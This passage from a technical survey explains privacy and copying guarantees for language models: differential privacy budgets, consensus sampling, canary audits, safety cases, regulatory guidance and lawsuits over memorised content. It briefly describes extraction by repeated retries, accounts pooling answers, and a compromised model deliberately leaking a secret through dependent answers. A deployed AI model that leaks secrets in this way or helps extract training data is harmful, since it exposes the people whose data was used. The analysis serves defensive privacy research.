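Further training on the same data adds to the privacy loss. If a developer fine-tunes a model every month on the same customer records with ε = 2, the total ε after a year is 24 under the basic composition rule. The limit on how much one record can multiply the probability of any output rises from 7.4 to about 26 billion. If each month's training uses only new records, each record is used in just one run and its total ε stays at 2. Losses also add up when two companies train on the same web page, although neither company's privacy accounting will include the other's loss.

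### Budgets that start afresh with each response

Vyas and colleagues define the divergence k in near access-freeness for one response to one prompt. Anchored Decoding, by He and colleagues, also gives each response a new budget, so ten responses with 300 nats each have a total budget of 3,000 nats. The method recalculates its deduction for suspicious prompts for each response and doesn't track how much earlier responses used.

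Repeated attempts make long passages easier to extract. If a system recites each 50-token piece of a chapter with probability 10%, it recites ten pieces in a row with probability 10^-10. But a user who can recognise the right continuation, perhaps because it keeps recurring, can retry each piece until it appears. This takes about ten attempts per piece, or 100 in all.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for consensus sampling. Their bounds apply per prompt, and leakage can accumulate over repeated calls. With R = 100, ten responses can together leak the 20-digit card number that is too long for one response to leak.

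Glukhov and colleagues prove a composition theorem for information censorship. If each answer leaks at most ε on average, n answers leak at most nε plus a term for the dependence between answers. The bound would fail without this term. Suppose the secret is a single bit. One answer is a random bit, and another repeats that bit if the secret is 0 and reverses it if the secret is 1. Each answer alone is a coin toss that reveals nothing, so nε is zero, but together they reveal the secret. The extra term is one bit, which is exactly the amount leaked.

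The term disappears if the answers are deterministic or independent once the secret is known. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that this could hold when every answer follows from a single true value, which seems plausible for ordinary factual questions. But a compromised model could deliberately produce dependent answers. The theorem also assumes a fixed set of questions, so it does not directly cover an attacker who chooses each question based on the last answer.

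### A million answers under four guarantees

Suppose a service gives a million answers, and the harm is that someone learns a 15-digit account number. A model trained without the number would produce it by chance with probability 10^-15. For the two DP methods, the number appears in one unit of data. For near access-freeness, the safe model was trained without it. For consensus sampling, the number is available to a compromised model but not to the safe models.

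The table uses VaultGemma's privacy parameters for DP training and illustrative values for the rest. The third column gives the chance that any one of the answers contains the entire number. The fourth gives the chance that a user who combines all the answers guesses the number on the first try.

| Method | Loss | Some answer contains the number | User works it out from all answers | Answers until the second limit disappears |
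|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP training | ε = 2, once | 7.5 × 10^-9 | 1.1 × 10^-10 | Never |
| Private prediction | ε = 0.01 per answer | 1.0 × 10^-9 | none | about 145,000 |
| Near access-freeness | 20 bits per answer | 0.001 | none | 3 |
| Consensus sampling | R = 100 per answer | 10^-7 | none | 8 |

In the third column, the limits for the last three methods assume that earlier answers have not helped the user write later prompts. The DP training guarantee doesn't need this assumption because it compares the user's entire session with the session they would have had with the reference model. It also adds δ only once, not a million times.

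Stricter settings help some methods more than others. Near access-freeness would last for a million answers if it allowed less than 0.00005 bits per answer, but the model could then hardly differ from the reference. Reducing R alone cannot get consensus sampling that low, because even with a single round, the choice between answering and abstaining can carry one bit. Fifty answers could therefore still reveal the number.

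DP training is the only method whose guarantee holds in the fourth column, but it is not the best choice for every harm. It limits the influence of a few units of data and would not stop a malicious developer from planting a flaw in the code that a model writes. Consensus sampling can limit the risk of that flaw, and the additive rule is enough if one flawed program causes the harm.

The worst-case figures may also be much higher than the real leakage. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* measured leakage in its experiments at about 17% of the amount its accounting counted. This is probably because the ensemble's models agreed on most tokens, and a token they all agree on reveals nothing about which model is the real one.

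### Private prediction over a long deployment

Counting every token against the privacy budget reduces accuracy in practice. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* tested the earlier system PMixED with a total ε of about 1. Over 100 tokens, PMixED kept at most 56% of the accuracy its models had gained from private data, and over a million tokens it kept 1% to 3%. At a million tokens, the best setting used the public model alone for 85% to 98% of queries, because using the private models more often would have exceeded the budget.

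The paper's own method kept 98% at every length tested, but its guarantee is weaker. PAC privacy limits the mutual information between the answers and the private data, which is the average amount the answers reveal. It assumes that the developer picked the training set at random from a known pool. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) proved that this leakage only adds up linearly, even if an attacker adapts each question to the previous answers. The system achieves this by tracking what an attacker could have learned so far and adjusting the noise accordingly.

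At 2^-32 nats per answer, a million answers leak at most 0.00023 nats. Someone trying to tell whether a particular record was in the training set then succeeds at most 51.08% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This limit on an average is again weak for rare secrets, because a total of 0.00023 nats still allows an attacker to guess a 15-digit number about once in 95,000 tries.

Hiding which data the developer used also does not keep text out of the answers. In one experiment, researchers forced half of the 128 candidate models to produce a planted string. At a strict setting, the system printed the string about half the time, whether or not the real model had memorized it.

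### Who the budget belongs to

A budget must be assigned to someone, and the composition theorems do not determine to whom. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (Rogers, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2020) describes a policy that LinkedIn deployed. Marketers ask which articles a group of members reads, and the system adds noise to the counts. Without noise, an analyst could expose one person by comparing the answers to two harmless questions, one about CEOs in India and the other about CEOs in India or at LinkedIn.

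Every analyst starts with the same information budget and call budget. The information budget corresponds to ε and falls with the results an analyst receives, and the call budget corresponds to δ. The service checks the remaining budget before running a query and deducts the amount actually used afterwards. Once an analyst has used up the budget, the service refuses further queries. It also tracks each analyst across several data centres, so an analyst can't get a new budget by switching to another one.

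The policy assumes that analysts do not pool their results. This assumption is reasonable for marketers with business accounts, but not for a public chatbot where anyone can register several times. In the private prediction example, with a limit of 1,000 answers per account, 145 cooperating accounts would reach the point where the guarantee ends.

A single worldwide budget would close this gap. But a million users would then share 145,000 answers, and one heavy user could exhaust them for everyone, even deliberately to shut the service down. The worldwide total is still the one that matters for a secret that anyone can republish. A budget per account makes more sense for harms that one person has to assemble from many answers, if the operator can make extra accounts hard to get.

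### Resets

LinkedIn's policy also assumes that the budgets can be refreshed because the data changes. LinkedIn keeps the data for 30 days, so later queries concern different activity. But a member who reads about the same illness every month is still exposed each month.

Other deployments include the time limit in the unit of privacy. *Mayfly* (2024) describes a Google system that collected travel statistics from more than 500 million devices with ε = 2 per device per week. A list of real uses of DP on the blog *Ted is writing things* includes a release with six metrics a day at ε = 0.44 each, or 2.64 per person per day. By the basic rule, someone whose data enter every release for a year has a total ε of 104 in the weekly system and 964 in the daily one. These guarantees protect what a person did in a given week or on a given day, but they give much less protection to a home address or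 a habit that shows up in the data every time.

A language model's private training data do not expire in this way. If a service keeps answering from the same documents and resets its budget every month, its yearly budget is 12 times the monthly one.

### Agents that make hundreds of calls

An AI agent may call a model hundreds of times for one task. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that small risks per query can accumulate in such use. If any one of 300 calls can ruin a task and each fails with probability 10^-6, the task fails with probability up to 0.03%. Over 10,000 tasks, up to three would fail on average.

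A developer can divide a total risk budget among a system's steps if those steps are fixed in advance. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) does this for systems in which cheaper models answer some questions and pass the rest to more expensive ones. Each accepted answer comes from one stage, so the errors from all stages add up to the system's total. A developer who tolerates a total risk of 5% could allow 1% at the first stage and 4% at the second. Dividing the budget according to cost gave 10.6% to 46.7% more accuracy per unit of cost than dividing it equally. The guarantee holds on average over questions and requires a form of exchangeability, as other conformal guarantees do. An agent that decides what to do next as it runs has no fixed list of stages, so it needs a running total of risk.

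That total has to include calls whose results nobody sees. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) counts every call that uses private data, including failed attempts and retries. In its example, the agent prepares four candidate prompts with at most eight attempts for each, at ε = 0.025 per attempt. The 32 attempts add 0.8, choosing among the candidates adds 0.3, and two later reads of the private memory add 0.25 each, for a total of 1.6. The analysis treats the record as containing all 32 attempts, even when the agent stops early.

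*Chance-Constrained Inference* instead counts only the errors in outputs that users see. Each choice suits the harm it addresses, because a false statement in a discarded draft misleads nobody, but private data that the agent read while writing the draft can still affect what it does next.

### When the budget runs out

A system that has used up its budget can refuse to answer, as LinkedIn's does, or continue without the private data. The personal agent in the example fills any remaining places with a public default prompt. A chatbot could similarly switch to a public model. Continuing without the private data preserves the guarantee, but unless the operator tells them, users may not notice that the answers have become less useful.

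The operator may want to raise the budget instead, especially if customers depend on the service. Raising it weakens the guarantee for earlier answers too, because an attacker can combine them with the new ones.

Zhu and colleagues used a limited number of private answers to label public images, then trained a new model on those labels. With 210,000 labels, the new model reached 91.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the chance of correctly guessing whether a record was in the private data stayed below 50.49%. Anyone can query the new model without limit and without further privacy loss, because its answers are post-processing of the labels. The method needs public data that resemble the private task, and the experiment involved sorting images into ten classes, which takes far fewer bits per answer than writing text.

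## What a deployer can claim: assumptions, audits and the law

A privacy theorem describes a training procedure, but a company that runs a chatbot wants to make a promise about the chatbot. For a model trained like VaultGemma, with ε = 2, the promise could read:

> For any one sequence of 1,024 tokens in our training data and any set of answers, the probability that our service gives an answer in that set is at most 7.4 times what it would be if we had trained without the sequence, plus 1.1 × 10^-10. This holds whatever prompts people send.

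### What the promise rests on

The theorem supports this promise only if the company's data, code and servers meet several conditions. The table also includes the condition that a secret occurs only once, which the company needs to promise anything about secrets.

| Condition | Evidence | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A secret occurs in only one sequence | A search of the data for copies and paraphrases | Each further copy multiplies the limit by about 7.4 |
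| The code clips every gradient and adds the full noise | Code review and audits | The true ε may be far above 2 |
| Nobody can predict the batches or the noise | A cryptographic random number generator with a secret seed | An observer may be able to subtract the noise |
| The stated ε counts every training run on the data | A log of all runs, including discarded ones | Picking the best of ten runs can raise ε to 20 |
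| The service uses the weights that training produced | A hash of the weights, checked on the server | The theorem is about a different model |
| Later training and document retrieval add no unprotected private text | Records of every later dataset | The added text has no guarantee |

*UniAud* (2025) lists random batches, clipping and noise as the parts of DP training where a flawed implementation can raise the real risk. Such flaws are easy to miss because the model still learns. For example, if a programmer averages the gradients in a batch and then clips the average, instead of clipping each gradient first, one example with an enormous gradient can determine the direction of the average and change it by up to 2 units. With VaultGemma's batch size, the noise on the average would have a standard deviation of about a millionth of a unit, which is far too small to hide that change.

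The proof also assumes perfect randomness, but computers usually generate noise from a short seed. Anyone who learns the seed can recompute the noise, so a company that publishes it to let others repeat the training run loses the guarantee. Computers also store numbers with limited precision, and the rounding can cause leaks. In 2012 Ilya Mironov showed that, because of this rounding, standard code for adding noise could produce certain results from one dataset but never from its neighbour.

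Predictable batches also weaken the guarantee. VaultGemma was trained on about four passes through its data. If an observer knew which four batches contained a sequence, the noise in those four steps would guarantee only an ε of about 25 at the same δ. A nine-digit number would then have no protection. This matters in practice because many training programs shuffle the data once and work through it in order, which is faster than drawing every batch at random.

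Some changes after training don't weaken the DP guarantee. Rounding the weights to make the model faster is post-processing, and so is fine-tuning on unrelated data. But if a company fine-tunes on customers' conversations without DP, those conversations have no guarantee, and any text from the original training data that customers pasted into them loses its guarantee.

### Audits with planted examples

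An audit can catch errors that a code review misses. The auditors plant an example in the training data and try to tell from the trained model whether it was there. Let h be the share of models trained with the example that their test flags, and f the share of models trained without it that the test flags by mistake. Under (ε, δ)-DP, h is at most e^ε · f + δ, so

ε ≥ ln((h − δ)/f).

The audit therefore gives a lower bound on the true ε, and the proof gives an upper bound. *SnapAudit* (2025) audits systems that put private documents into prompts. It uses conservative estimates, low for h and high for f, so that chance is unlikely to inflate the result.

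*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis et al., 2022) describes an audit that exposed a faulty implementation of a new clipping method, in which the code miscalculated how much noise to add. The method's developers had reported 98% accuracy on handwritten digits with ε = 0.21. The auditors trained 100,000 models with one altered image in the data and 100,000 without it. Their test flagged 4.9% of the models trained with the image and 0.17% of the others. At ε = 0.21, the first rate could be only about 1.2 times the second, but it was 28 times as high. The auditors concluded with 99.99999999% confidence that the true ε was at least 2.79.

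Nobody can train a large language model 200,000 times. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, therefore plant many examples, called canaries, in a single run:

1. The auditor prepares the canaries and tosses a coin for each one to decide whether it goes into the training data.
2. The developer trains the model once, on the ordinary data and the chosen canaries.
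3. The auditor scores every canary, for example by how well the model predicts it.
4. The auditor guesses that the canaries with the highest scores were in the data and those with the lowest scores were not, and makes no guess about the rest.
5. The auditor compares the guesses with the coin tosses.

If δ = 0, DP limits the probability of a correct guess to e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 88% for ε = 2. Many correct guesses are therefore evidence of a larger ε. The table shows how much 100 guesses can establish.

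| Correct guesses out of 100 | Lower limit on ε, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 60 | 0.1 |
| 80 | 1.0 |
| 94 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 |

The auditor needs at least 94 correct guesses to contradict a stated ε of 2. Even a perfect score establishes only that ε is at least 3.5, so an audit of this size cannot distinguish an ε of 4 from an ε of 40.

More canaries allow more guesses, but *UniAud* notes that one-run audits lose power as the number of canaries grows. Each canary also changes the model slightly, which can disturb the scores of the others. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) looks for canaries that avoid this problem. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes a two-token canary for fine-tuned language models. Each token occurs exactly once in the fine-tuning data, but never next to the other, so a model should be unlikely to predict the pair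 unless it has seen the canary.

Other improvements extract more information from the same run. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a method in which canaries are sorted into small sets, the model is trained on one random member of each, and the auditor tries to pick it out. A random guess among ten canaries is right only 10% of the time, so a correct guess is stronger evidence than with a coin toss. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) criticises earlier methods for reducing every score to a yes-or-no guess. It obtains tighter limits by using the whole distribution of scores, which it conjectures is close to a bell curve. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) treats the coin tosses as a message sent over a noisy channel and works out when a single run can be enough. Its method also detected violations in flawed implementations.

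A low audit result is hard to interpret. If an audit of a model with a stated ε of 2 gives a lower limit of 0.5, the stated value may be correct, or the true ε may be 20 and the test too weak to detect it. Audits are much looser when the auditor sees only the finished model instead of every training step. Even then, someone must plant the canaries before training starts, so an outsider cannot run this kind of audit on a model that is already public. An audit also does not show whether a real secret occurs in 11 sequences, or whether the company's servers run the audited model.

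### From a theorem to a safety case

A regulator deciding whether to allow a service needs an argument that covers all these conditions. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes presenting it as a safety case, a format six British industries already use. The developer lists the unacceptable outcomes, justifies its assumptions about the setting, and argues that the parts of the system are unlikely to cause those outcomes, alone or together. The paper focuses on catastrophes and gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe over a deployment, but the format also suits smaller harms.

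Suppose the unacceptable outcome is that a service reveals any of 100,000 account numbers, each of which has 15 digits and occurs in one training sequence. With VaultGemma's privacy parameters, the probability that a million answers reveal a given number is at most 7.5 × 10^-9. The probability that they reveal any of the 100,000 is therefore at most 0.075%, which meets the 0.1% target.

But this limit assumes that every condition behind the promise holds. If there is a 1% chance of a serious bug in the code, the total limit rises to about 1.1%, and reducing ε would barely lower it. To stay below 0.1%, the company has to be 99.975% sure that all the conditions hold together, or show that the model would rarely leak even if one of them failed. Tests can help show that leaks would be rare. Tests of VaultGemma found no memorization in about a million samples, which is evidence about the actual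 model whether or not its code was correct.

Clymer and colleagues warn that good behaviour in evaluations may not carry over to deployment, because the evaluations can miss rare inputs or differ from real use. A limit that holds for every prompt avoids both problems.

A provable guarantee still depends on assumptions about the deployment. If someone steals the weights, a model trained with differential privacy keeps its guarantee, but methods that add a protective sampling step lose theirs. A developer who uses consensus sampling also has to justify assuming that enough of the models are safe.

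No theorem covers the part of a safety case about help with weapons, so it has to rest on tests and trials. Clymer and colleagues describe how an argument from inability would work. A red team, playing the attackers, lists ways to cause the harm and designs tasks a model would have to complete to help. The developer then shows that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning. But it is hard to show that the red team thought of everything real attackers might try.

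They also recommend that independent experts argue in a "risk case" that the system is dangerous, and that auditors withdraw approval if an assumption stops being true. A DP claim should be reviewed again after events such as another fine-tuning run, a new retrieval database, or the discovery of duplicates in the training data.

### What NIST and European regulators look for

NIST published the final version of its guidelines on DP claims, by Near and colleagues, in March 2025. They give the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a database, a promise that DP does not justify. With ε = 2, someone who thought it 10% likely that a person's record was in the data could become 45% sure. The guidelines arrange the factors to consider in a pyramid and describe "privacy hazards", which are common mistakes in applying the mathematics. They help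 a buyer evaluate a claim but do not certify any product.

In the European Union, a developer may want to claim that its model is anonymous, because data protection law does not apply to anonymous information. In Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, rejects the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous and asks regulators to assess each claim separately. A model can count as anonymous only if the likelihood is "insignificant" both that someone extracts personal data about people in the training set and that queries produce such data, intentionally or not. Regulators have to consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. According to IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI*, the developer has to supply evidence, including on attacks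 that try to reconstruct training data.

Methods that limit only a service's outputs can support the argument about queries but not the one about extraction from the weights. DP training helps with both, because reading the weights and sending prompts are both post-processing. However, the opinion is about people, whereas VaultGemma's guarantee is for single sequences. The opinion also sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", so a developer cannot know in advance which ε would satisfy a regulator.

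### Whether the weights are a copy

An output guarantee does not establish what the weights contain, and copyright holders have started to sue over the weights. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached opposite results within a week of each other.

GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians in Germany, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. The Munich court ruled that memorizing the lyrics in the model and delivering them to a user were both acts of reproduction, as Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*. An exception for text and data mining covered the copies made to prepare the training data, but not the training itself. The court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models" (Taylor Wessing, 2025) and considered it irrelevant exactly how memorization works.

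The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London. Getty dropped a central part of its case because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom (Tobitt, 2025). The court still had to decide whether the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. The judge concluded that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are the product of patterns learned in training (quoted in the legal database IRIS Merlin).

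The two courts disagreed partly because the evidence before them differed. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) reports that simple prompts had produced the lyrics in the Munich case, while the London court found no memorization in the model before it. Both findings are plausible, since Cooper and colleagues found that one model had memorized most of one novel and hardly any of another.

Neither ruling is final. OpenAI appealed, and Preiss and Hersey (2025), in *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*, expected the appeal to focus on whether memorization counts as reproduction. In December 2025, Getty received permission to appeal. It argues that an "infringing copy" does not have to contain an actual copy. According to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*, the judge who granted permission noted that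 no court had considered this point for an AI model. The Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for 10 November 2026.

The Munich court went further in July 2026, in a case against the music generator Suno. GEMA had used prompts that gave only a song's title, lyrics and style, and repeated each between 4 and 176 times. Repetition matters because an output with a 1% chance of appearing in each attempt has an 83% chance of appearing at least once in 176 attempts. The court held that a model can contain a reproduction even if it stores the song only as a statistically likely sequence of tokens. According to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case*, the court ordered Suno to stop storing six works in its model's parameters. Suno can still appeal.

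A company cannot comply with such an order by adding a sampler that blocks copies, because the sampler leaves the weights unchanged. It would have to retrain without the works or find another way to remove them from the weights. DP training could have prevented the problem only for a song that appeared in very few units of data.

American courts may take a different approach. According to Taylor Wessing, the court in *Kadrey v. Meta* treated memorization only as evidence of harm to the market for the books, and found little proof of it. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending copyright lawsuits over generative AI. They think courts applying current law will most likely find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract from the model's outputs, though they consider this outcome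 unsatisfying as policy. If they are right, a proved limit on copying could help a company that keeps its weights private. It would probably help much less if the company published the weights, since anyone could then run the model without the sampler.

The EU's Court of Justice is considering its first case on generative AI, which a Hungarian publisher brought against Google over its chatbot Gemini. In November 2026 the court's adviser, Szpunar, recommended that it not answer the questions about training (Szpunar, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). His reasons were that there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of press publications (CJEU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He nevertheless took the provisional view that training on protected works involves reproducing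 them.

Szpunar also concluded that a chatbot may infringe publishers' rights when it retrieves news articles and reuses them in its answers. A guarantee about training data does not cover such reuse, because the article reaches the model through the prompt.
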